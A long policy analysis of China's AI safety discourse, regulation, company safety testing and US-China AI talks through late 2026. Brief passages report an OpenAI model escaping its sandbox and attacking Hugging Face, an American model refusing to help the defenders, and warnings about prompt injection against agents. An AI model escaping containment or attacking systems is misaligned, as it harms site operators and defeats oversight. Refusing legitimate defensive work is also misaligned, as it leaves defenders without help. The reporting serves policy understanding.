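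The main signatories of statements from the first two meetings included Fu Ying, Xue Lan and leaders of Huang's academy. Two people from companies also signed: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and, in a personal capacity, Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Zhang's signature did not mean that Zhipu was already testing for these dangers. In a technical paper from the same period, the company defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content.

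Few Chinese experts have proposed spending as much on safety as participants in the dialogues did. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, and two other prominent figures proposed that companies devote at least 10 to 20 per cent of their funding or staff to safety. An executive at Ant Group claimed that nearly 20 per cent of the technical staff on its large models already worked on ethics, but Zhou, Ng and Tse could not verify this.

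The Singapore Consensus has involved many more people but requires less of them. Singapore's government brought scientists together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on the most important problems for safety research. The first report covered assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling them after release. In the second report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that other measures do not prevent.

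Five of the fourteen members of the 2026 steering committee came from Chinese institutions: Yao, Xue, Zhou Bowen, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The contributors included researchers from a Chinese government institute and staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. They worked alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The report's priorities include several subjects that are awkward for Chinese companies. Its contributors recommend that developers of open-weight models test them before release for the worst that someone could do by retraining them. They also want better ways to test models that can detect when they are being tested, and clear red lines for systems that could undermine human control. But Bengio and colleagues stress that the report is a scientific consensus, not a policy document. They argue that countries can often share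 safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. That is a good reason to cooperate, but it also makes taking part weak evidence of what a company or government would give up.

### Whether the signatories represent the profession

Prominent signatories do not represent Chinese AI researchers as a whole, because meeting organisers choose people who are already interested in AI safety. Zhou, Ng and Tse call the Chinese participants in the dialogues a "small but influential group", and the same people appear repeatedly. Xue Lan, for example, signed the dialogues' statements, helped lead the Singapore Consensus and chaired the committee that wrote China's 2021 ethical norms.

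The Singapore list has nobody under DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax, the start-ups whose engineers had shown little interest in catastrophic risks when foreigners visited. But Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba wrote an article with leading Chinese legal scholars for the journal *Science*. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they acknowledged that misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks" and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, but also praised Chinese regulation for leaving scientific research and open release largely alone.

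Other experts accept that AI could escape control but don't treat it as urgent. In a report published in late 2025 or early 2026, a major think tank affiliated with the Chinese state acknowledged this risk from AGI. It ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority for government because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, according to a later issue of AI Safety in China.

Interviews give a little more evidence of scepticism. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing better and better AI until the process no longer needs people. Participants who knew the Chinese research community said scepticism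 about such an explosion was widespread there.

This is weak evidence about Chinese researchers. The study recruited people from American companies and from universities, and it calls its international comparisons speculative. The only participant it quotes on China is a professor from China who had raised the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social network. People there, who are not necessarily AI researchers, thought an explosion was impossible or years away. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested in making money. Visitors to those companies described them in much the same way.

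The professor did not share this lack of concern and expected companies to try to remove humans from AI research "by all means". German and British participants described similar scepticism in their own countries, and academics in general were more doubtful than people at frontier companies. A Chinese academic who dismisses an intelligence explosion may therefore have more in common with a professor in Germany than with a Chinese official. The interviews took place before the rapid advances of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

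The joint statements are still a useful guide to which ideas are likely to reach the government, but they do not show how many Chinese scientists would support a limit on their own work.

### What the Chinese public thinks

Surveys of ordinary citizens measure public opinion rather than researchers' views. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,036 in China. They used quotas to match each country's population by age, gender and education. When they asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", support was high in all seven countries and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

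The researchers then showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.072), so they may have a weak preference for safety or none.

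The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the answers are weak evidence of views on losing control of frontier AI. An earlier poll, by the Chinese news outlet *The Paper* in March 2024, found that 63 per cent of respondents agreed that continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. But more than two-thirds of them were under 35, and Zhou, Ng and Tse point out that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant in the poll.

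Chinese respondents in the seven-country survey preferred government control to self-regulation by companies, as Americans did. They also preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference and people in the other five countries favoured international rules. Chinese leaders therefore have little reason to expect public pressure for a binding agreement on AI, although the survey did not ask about an agreement with the United States.

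## What Chinese regulators and companies have done

The Chinese government already sets national rules for AI, which is roughly the system the Chinese respondents preferred. Companies need official permission to offer a chatbot to the public, and in 2023 they had to wait months for it. But the binding rules mostly cover content, data and user protection. Officials usually address weapons and loss of control in non-binding guidance.

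### Permission to launch a chatbot

The most important rules are the CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI services, which date from August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must register it and pass a security assessment before launch. The provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A technical standard from April 2025 gives detailed criteria for these assessments, covering 31 categories of risk.

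Provincial authorities review each service before the national regulator, the CAC, which keeps a register of approved services. Companies are in touch with the CAC every week and sometimes every day, according to Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. By his account, the Chinese government's most expensive intervention in its AI industry came in 2023, when companies that had built rivals to ChatGPT could not launch them for about six months because officials were still writing the standards.

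Labenz cites this delay as proof that Beijing will slow its own companies down. The delay is good evidence that the government will accept a commercial loss to keep control of a new technology, but weaker evidence that China would accept a pause in developing frontier models. It affected every Chinese developer, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so no company lost its home market to a competitor that was free to launch. Companies could also keep training better models while they waited for permission.

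The main measures differ widely in what they ask of companies.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who is responsible | Main risks covered | Cost to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of generative AI services (2023) | Registration and a security assessment before public launch | CAC, after a provincial review | Forbidden content, discrimination, violations of individual rights | High: no launch without approval |
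| Labelling rules | Labels on AI-generated content | CAC | Deception | Low |
| AI companion rule (in force July 2026) | No AI partners for minors; steps against addiction | CAC and four other agencies | Emotional dependence, harm to children | Loss of young users |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Nothing compulsory | TC260, the standards committee, writes it | Many, including weapons and loss of control | None unless companies choose to follow it |
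| Emergency-response guidelines (2025) | Plans, drills, monitoring and reports, as recommended practice | TC260 writes them | Harmful content, data leaks, cyberattacks | Staff and monitoring systems |
| Export controls on AI technology (draft, October 2026) | Registration now, licences later for some transfers abroad | Commerce Ministry, with the science ministry | Malicious code, spread of sensitive technology | Paperwork for most; a ban for a few technologies |

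The CAC's review would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A model can pass a test on politically sensitive questions and still help someone make a pathogen. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, describes a July 2026 study that found that political requirements are increasingly embedded in the country's technical standards for generative AI (HRIC, 2026). Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, conclude that existing measures mainly address content and ordinary security problems.

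The review also comes late, when a company offers a service to the public, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally without needing approval. Researchers who worry about self-improving AI expect much of the danger to arise during such internal use.

Even so, the review would be useful if the government decided to take catastrophic risks seriously. The CAC already has a register, a testing procedure and the power to refuse a launch. It could require tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons by adding them to its criteria, without a new agency.

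### Companions and agents

Newer rules address dangers to individual users. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that officials softened many parts of a December 2025 draft but tightened its protection of children. Labenz places the regulation in a longer tradition of rules on how internet companies treat the public, including rules on recommendation algorithms, fraud against elderly people and the treatment of delivery workers.

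These rules are more than talk, because companies lose users and engineering time by complying with them. But the rules address familiar harms that happen inside China, and protecting children from addictive software is popular, so a government could adopt them without giving any thought to superintelligence.

Agents are a harder case because their failures can be small examples of lost control. Officials responded quickly when the agent OpenClaw became a craze in early 2026. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page to trick an agent into leaking data. It also warned that the agent could misinterpret what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's name. The manual drew attention to the spread of misinformation.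 A topic about it received more than a million views on a popular social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

The warnings alerted users to risks but did not stop companies from offering agents. The CAC then issued its own guidance on agents, and TC260 made agent safety one of its priorities for standards in 2026. Chinese lawmakers have also drafted a cybercrime law that, according to Labenz, would require monitoring for the mass generation of malicious code. If it passes, it will be one of the few binding measures aimed at a form of misuse that also alarms Western governments.

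### How guidance could become binding

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, working with CNCERT on the first two. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications, and wider effects on society. Zhang and colleagues note that it covers the spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as well as loss of human control. Version 2.0 added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle. It also includes a way to grade risks by where a system is used, how widely, and how intelligent it is.

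None of this is binding on companies. The framework guides the people who write later standards, and some of its ideas may reach companies that way.

Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Trump. Earlier that month, Concordia AI had reported that the CAC itself was flagging loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. TC260 also raised the question about self-improving AI that MIRI added to its list in September. A sceptic could suspect that Beijing wanted to look responsible before the summit, and the timing neither confirms this nor rules it out. The first two versions also came out in September, which suggests a yearly routine, but Xi met the American president later in both of those autumns too.

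The emergency-response guidelines, also from TC260, are more practical. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the second. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, be ready to suspend a service, and notify regulators of significant incidents. But AI Safety in China found that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and loss of control not at all.

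In February 2025 the government's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The inference is plausible but not strong, because the list also includes network data security, and an official could have added AI with large data leaks in mind.

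The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law has the force of law, but its new article on AI sets out what the state will do, such as supporting research and improving risk monitoring. AI Safety in China points out that the article gives developers no new legal duties.

Technical standards are the more promising route. The April 2025 standard is formally only a recommendation, but it provides the criteria for the assessments that companies must pass before launch. If TC260 added tests for dangerous capabilities to it, companies would have a strong reason to run them. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety, which held its first meeting on 31 March 2026. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs it, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, a police research institute and other official bodies. At that meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", Concordia AI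 reports. A scientist worried about loss of control is therefore in charge of drafting. Zhang and colleagues recommend going further and legally requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain frontier safety policies.

### What CnAISDA can do

CnAISDA looks more like a Western safety institute from abroad than from within China. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, and its founding document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". An NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA.

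In October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers. Its official address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its leaders were eminent, but all had other jobs. They included Zhou, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.

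The government may still be serious despite the loose structure. Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organisations, and Beijing did not have to choose among rivals with good claims to the job. The lack of money and staff is a stronger reason for doubt, because an organisation without either can hold meetings and represent China abroad but cannot spend months testing a model.

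By July 2026 CnAISDA was an established host of international discussions, but it was still a network. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo credited China's growing ability to test frontier models to the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other member institutions. AI Frontiers had suggested that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be strong evidence of concern among Chinese leaders. So far, that role seems to be going to TC260's working group, where Zhou is chairman and Wei is a vice-chairman. Foreign governments that want to influence how China tests its models may have more success approaching Zhou and Wei in their TC260 roles than going through CnAISDA, which was set up to receive foreigners.

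### What Chinese companies test and promise

Concordia AI found that five of ten major Chinese developers had recently published a safety evaluation, a finding Labenz discussed after his July 2026 trip. That share is higher than one would expect from the Moonshot engineers' remarks, but lower than the companies' own promises imply.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed a pledge organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and to keep testing their models afterwards, including with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The CAC already required an assessment before the launch of a public service, so part of the pledge added no new obligation, but the promise to keep testing the models themselves was more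 demanding.

At WAIC in July 2025, CnAISDA presented an updated version that asked companies to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Five new companies signed. DeepSeek did not, but it has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to what it does in private. But outsiders can't check unpublished tests, so a foreign government could not rely on them in an agreement.

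The failure to meet the Seoul commitments is more serious. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Labenz reported the following summer that the Chinese companies had still not published their frameworks.

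His best guess is that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping if they published their own. This fits both what engineers told other visitors and the fact that the one prominent Chinese framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. But the companies knew how their system worked when they signed. If they thought they could not publish such a document, they should not have promised one, and foreign negotiators have good reason to keep this in mind.

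The Shanghai framework gives an idea of what the missing documents could contain. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before going further. "Red lines" mark unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or release. In biology, a model crosses one red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. Developers can use existing tests of biological knowledge to see how close a model is to that line. The two organisations published results for Chinese and foreign models alongside the framework, and the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The organisations offer the framework as an example for others and have no power to impose it.

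Chinese organisations also publish results that embarrass Chinese companies. In late 2025 CAICT tested fifteen code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often an amateur could get complete attack code out of them. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT invited companies to submit models for safety tests in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. Entry is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can stay away.

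Concordia AI's risk monitor covers models whether or not their developers volunteer them. Concordia compares 47 frontier models on risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and publishes the results in Chinese and English. In August 2026, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Chinese open-weight models tended to score lower on safety than on capability in its comparison. An evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind them in safety.

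There were signs of change in the autumn. In September, Concordia reported that the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, had a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step so that it can find problems while it can still withdraw the model. In October, it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi was curbing its model's use for cyberattacks. The change could be explained by Xi's July speech or by the events of the summer, when it became clear what several powerful models could do to computer networks.

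### American companies by the same measures

The best American companies do better than the Chinese ones on most of these measures, but American companies as a group do not. Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead in safety. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety organisation, tried to break through models' safeguards and found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still. Anthropic sponsors Labenz's podcast, but Gleave's results and Concordia's data both support this claim.

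American companies have also weakened promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once committed to specific actions if its models reached specific levels of danger. Labenz says Anthropic dropped these firm commitments, and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described what remained as a "trust us" regime. Anthropic sponsors Labenz, so his criticism of it carries more weight than his praise.

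The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments never carried out their promise and published nothing that anyone could hold them to. Anthropic broke its promise, but it had published a detailed policy, so outsiders could see exactly what it gave up. Still, a Chinese diplomat could reasonably ask why Beijing should trust voluntary American policies that companies can rewrite when competition intensifies.

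China requires companies to obtain approval before they launch a model, but it does not make developers plan for catastrophic risks, and the official review can leave those risks out. Two American states do require such planning. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including weapons and models that evade control. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law with a 72-hour reporting deadline. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither law requires a company to obtain approval before it launches a model.

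Strong safeguards also failed to prevent an alarming incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. An American model refused to help with the defence, so the defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, cites this in the collection by Graylin and colleagues as evidence that American and Chinese interests are not simply opposed. The incident also complicates rankings that always count a refusal as safe, because this refusal denied help to the defenders.

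### Regulating the service or the model

China regulates the services that companies build on AI models but largely not the models themselves. American safety researchers tend to ask what the most dangerous person could do with a model once anyone can download it. These approaches lead to opposite conclusions about open-weight release.

Labenz thinks each side has a point. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters, so a person in a mental health crisis is not going to run one on a laptop. That person will use an app, and the company behind it can add a monitor that cuts off dangerous conversations. For harms of this kind, it makes sense to regulate the app. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) also urge policymakers to look closely at how people deploy Chinese open models before acting.

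The argument fails for attackers with money and skill. A criminal group or a hostile government can rent the necessary computers, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, so rules for services don't reach them. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

Chinese officials and researchers seem comfortable with this partly because they believe they could withdraw a dangerous model within China. The government could press cloud companies to stop running it and have websites remove it. Labenz says that "the Chinese internet does forget", contrary to what people in the West assume about the internet. He finds it plausible that the authorities could even locate an unregistered operation by its electricity use.

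This confidence is probably excessive even within China. Electricity use might expose a data centre, but not a copy of the weights on a hard drive or a smaller model derived from the original. The plan does not work outside China, because Beijing cannot order foreign companies to delete their copies and no other government has comparable control over its internet. If someone abroad used a Chinese model to create a contagious pathogen, the disease could spread to China. Beijing therefore has a selfish reason to test models for biological risks before release, whatever it thinks of American arguments about safety.

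Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to release their models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that start-ups do so to attract investors and talent, and that companies short of chips struggle to serve many users while training their next models. Free models also put pressure on expensive American ones. Limiting open release would therefore hurt Chinese companies much more than a labelling rule would, and the government would lose something it offers to developing countries.

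### The October export rules

In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The same month, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to stop publishing weights. He offered three possible explanations for the difference between the two accounts: the laboratories did not yet know about the plan, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than a general move to closed models.

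The proposal that followed supports the third explanation. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson told reporters that criminals or other non-state groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control.

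The proposed export controls would apply when a company installs a restricted Chinese model on a customer's servers abroad, but not when people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, so most foreign customers would notice little change. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as a way to let companies expand overseas while the government monitors transfers of sensitive technology.

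The draft would place some of its lightest controls on open release. A developer that published restricted technology would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied, and the controls would not cover technology that was already public. The draft makes most sense as a compromise that keeps the benefits of openness for now, while giving the state a record of what leaves the country and the legal means to tighten the rules later. It would be an odd way to protect an industry from foreign rivals, since anyone can download an open model. It would be an even odder way to prevent misuse, because the ministry would examine an installation for one known customer more closely than a release to the whole world.

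Any very capable coding model might be able to write and alter malicious software. If officials applied the ban on malicious-code technology to general-purpose models with that ability, it would limit which models companies could publish. The ministry's assurance that most AI technology will remain free to export suggests that it intends a narrower ban, covering, for example, purpose-built tools.

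The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the Chinese government could introduce "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier model releases.

Companies had to begin registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared, although public consultation on the final rules ran until 15 November. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

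## What government talks have produced

China has made very few commitments on AI to the United States. A commitment to another government is harder to drop than the rules China sets for its own companies, which it can change whenever it likes. By late November 2026, both governments had confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials had also announced understandings that do not appear in China's published summaries.

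| Item | First public step | Confirmed by both governments? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks under Biden | Leaders' meeting in San Francisco, November 2023 | Yes | One session, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement, November 2024 | Yes | No published procedure |
| AI dialogue under Trump | Chinese announcement, 19 May 2026 | Yes, in September | Talks in New York on 20 September; another session due in November |
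| Incident channel | US proposal, 20 September 2026 | Yes, by 26 September | No staff, threshold or procedure announced by 17 November |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | US Treasury secretary's speech, 10 November 2026 | No | Unknown |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury secretary's interview, 20 November 2026 | Not in China's summary of the leaders' meeting | No published text |

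### Declarations with many signatories

In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, alongside the United States, the European Union and more than twenty other countries. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. China thereby endorsed a description of the dangers that many Western safety researchers would accept, but the declaration did not oblige any government to test a model, hold one back or report an accident.

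China's later choices seem to have depended on the wording of each text. It took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit statement, which focused on inclusion and sustainability, while the United States and Britain refused. China and the United States also backed each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. Counting signatures would make China look less cooperative than the United States in 2024 and more cooperative in 2025, but would not show whether either country would accept a limit on its own companies.

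### The wrong people in Geneva

The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In separate accounts, the US called the talks "candid and constructive" and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but they issued no joint statement and announced no project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and that the Chinese side objected strongly to US restrictions, including those on AI chips.

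In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the United States sent technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Neither group was well placed to give the other what it wanted, because the Chinese experts could say little about how a Chinese laboratory tests its models and the American experts could not change trade policy.

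The list of Chinese participants makes this contrast a little less sharp. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, but the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT also took part. Beijing chose to put diplomats in charge even though technical agencies were present. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as the two countries had once used climate talks. The American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated AI more as a specialised security problem.

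China and the United States also disagreed about who should write international rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The United States did not endorse that, and preferred to talk about building "global consensus" rather than about rules or standards.

Singer argues that Washington was right in 2024 to reject "chips for safety", an exchange of looser export controls for Chinese safety commitments, and should reject it again. If he is right about what the Chinese delegation wanted, the Geneva talks are better evidence of what Beijing hoped to get in return for cooperating than of how seriously it took the risks, because a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still seek concessions.

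### One sentence on nuclear weapons, then a long gap

The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place. After his last meeting with Xi, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The official Chinese summary included the same point. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

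The commitment was probably easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It also leaves out the more likely danger, which is that a leader with only a few minutes to respond could act on a false warning produced by AI because nobody had time to check it. That leader would still control the decision in the sense of the Lima statement. Sun Chenghao's proposal to go through nuclear systems step by step would address this gap, but the governments have not announced anything like it.

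According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration was lukewarm about restarting the AI talks after it took office in January 2025, and negotiations about AI mostly concerned chips and access to computing power. Many people had expected Trump to restart the talks. More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the next formal exchange.

Singer argued in May 2026 that conditions had since improved. New models had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks produced results similar to Anthropic's. Singer recommended that the two governments start by discussing how to test models, but withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive information and any specialist biological knowledge that could itself increase the danger.

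### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement, although Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both discussed the subject on television.

Trump and Bessent described it differently. Trump told Fox News he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them while the two countries were competing, because "It does not really work that way too much". Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Bessent's goal required much less of the American industry than a limit on development would.

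The governments' written accounts of the visit also differed. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that "Washington came away advertising deals" and Beijing "a doctrine". The doctrine was a general principle for how the two countries should treat each other. If Chinese officials see the AI dialogue as part of that principle, they may judge it by American conduct in areas unrelated to AI.

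Over the summer the Chinese government disclosed little about its plans. On 7 September, when a reporter asked about forthcoming AI talks, it said only that the two sides were in communication, according to China.com.cn, a state news site. The next day three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless, but its negotiators still met the Americans twelve days later.

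A Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Most of the agenda was trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one short sentence on AI at the end, which says only that the two teams discussed it.

Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and might meet again in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how the system would work. The next day, in an interview covered in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold AI safety talks in Shenzhen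 in two months"), he said the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline. He also named runaway agents and non-state actors among the risks he wanted to discuss.

According to CCTV News, China's Commerce Ministry told reporters on 24 September that He and Bessent, who lead the two sides, had held the "first" dialogue on AI within the trade consultations, and that the two countries would follow it up there. The ministry did not mention an incident channel.

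The most useful result of the New York talks may be that a vice-premier, who can call on several ministries, now leads the Chinese side. The diplomats who led it in Geneva in 2024 could not direct the agencies that manage AI. But Bessent and He are both economic officials, and they now discuss AI in the same talks as tariffs. A trade dispute could therefore delay discussion of AI safety even if neither side wanted that.

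Greer said that controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. If so, Chinese officials agreed to talks that left out the subject that had interested them most in Geneva. That was a change but not necessarily a sacrifice, because their delegation had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly. In the same round of negotiations, China secured an arrangement to cut tariffs on US$30 billion of trade and an extension of earlier trade agreements.

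### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

Two days before the New York meeting, CNN published a story, retold in Huxiu's commentary, that shows why governments might want a hotline. During the conflict between the United States and Iran in the spring, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off, and special forces were preparing to board until a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

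Neither government has linked this episode to the incident channel, and Bessent had already been talking about a protocol with China in May. The commentary suggests that the episode led to the channel, because the story, the talks and the announcement all came within nine days.

The episode is more useful as a test of what the channel would have to cover. An analyst had believed a false report, and American forces could have boarded a Chinese ship before anyone in Washington thought of the error as an AI incident. Nobody had misused a model, and no model had escaped. A channel limited to warnings about malfunctions its users had already recognised would not have helped. Quickly asking about the ship's cargo might have helped, if the Americans had been willing to ask and to believe the answer.

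### What the two governments announced in Washington

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. Under that item, the two countries would establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

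The American version was almost the same, apart from the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI. Beijing may have agreed to let Trump use his preferred term, but it has not used the term itself, even in its summaries of later meetings. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that the White House can announce that China has agreed to something when Chinese officials do not act as if they have agreed.

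There is no such doubt about the dialogue and the channel themselves. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications. An American proposal became a shared commitment within six days, which is quick for these two governments, and both sides stated it in nearly identical words. The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing and handling crises "as soon as possible", but the Chinese text does not connect it to AI.

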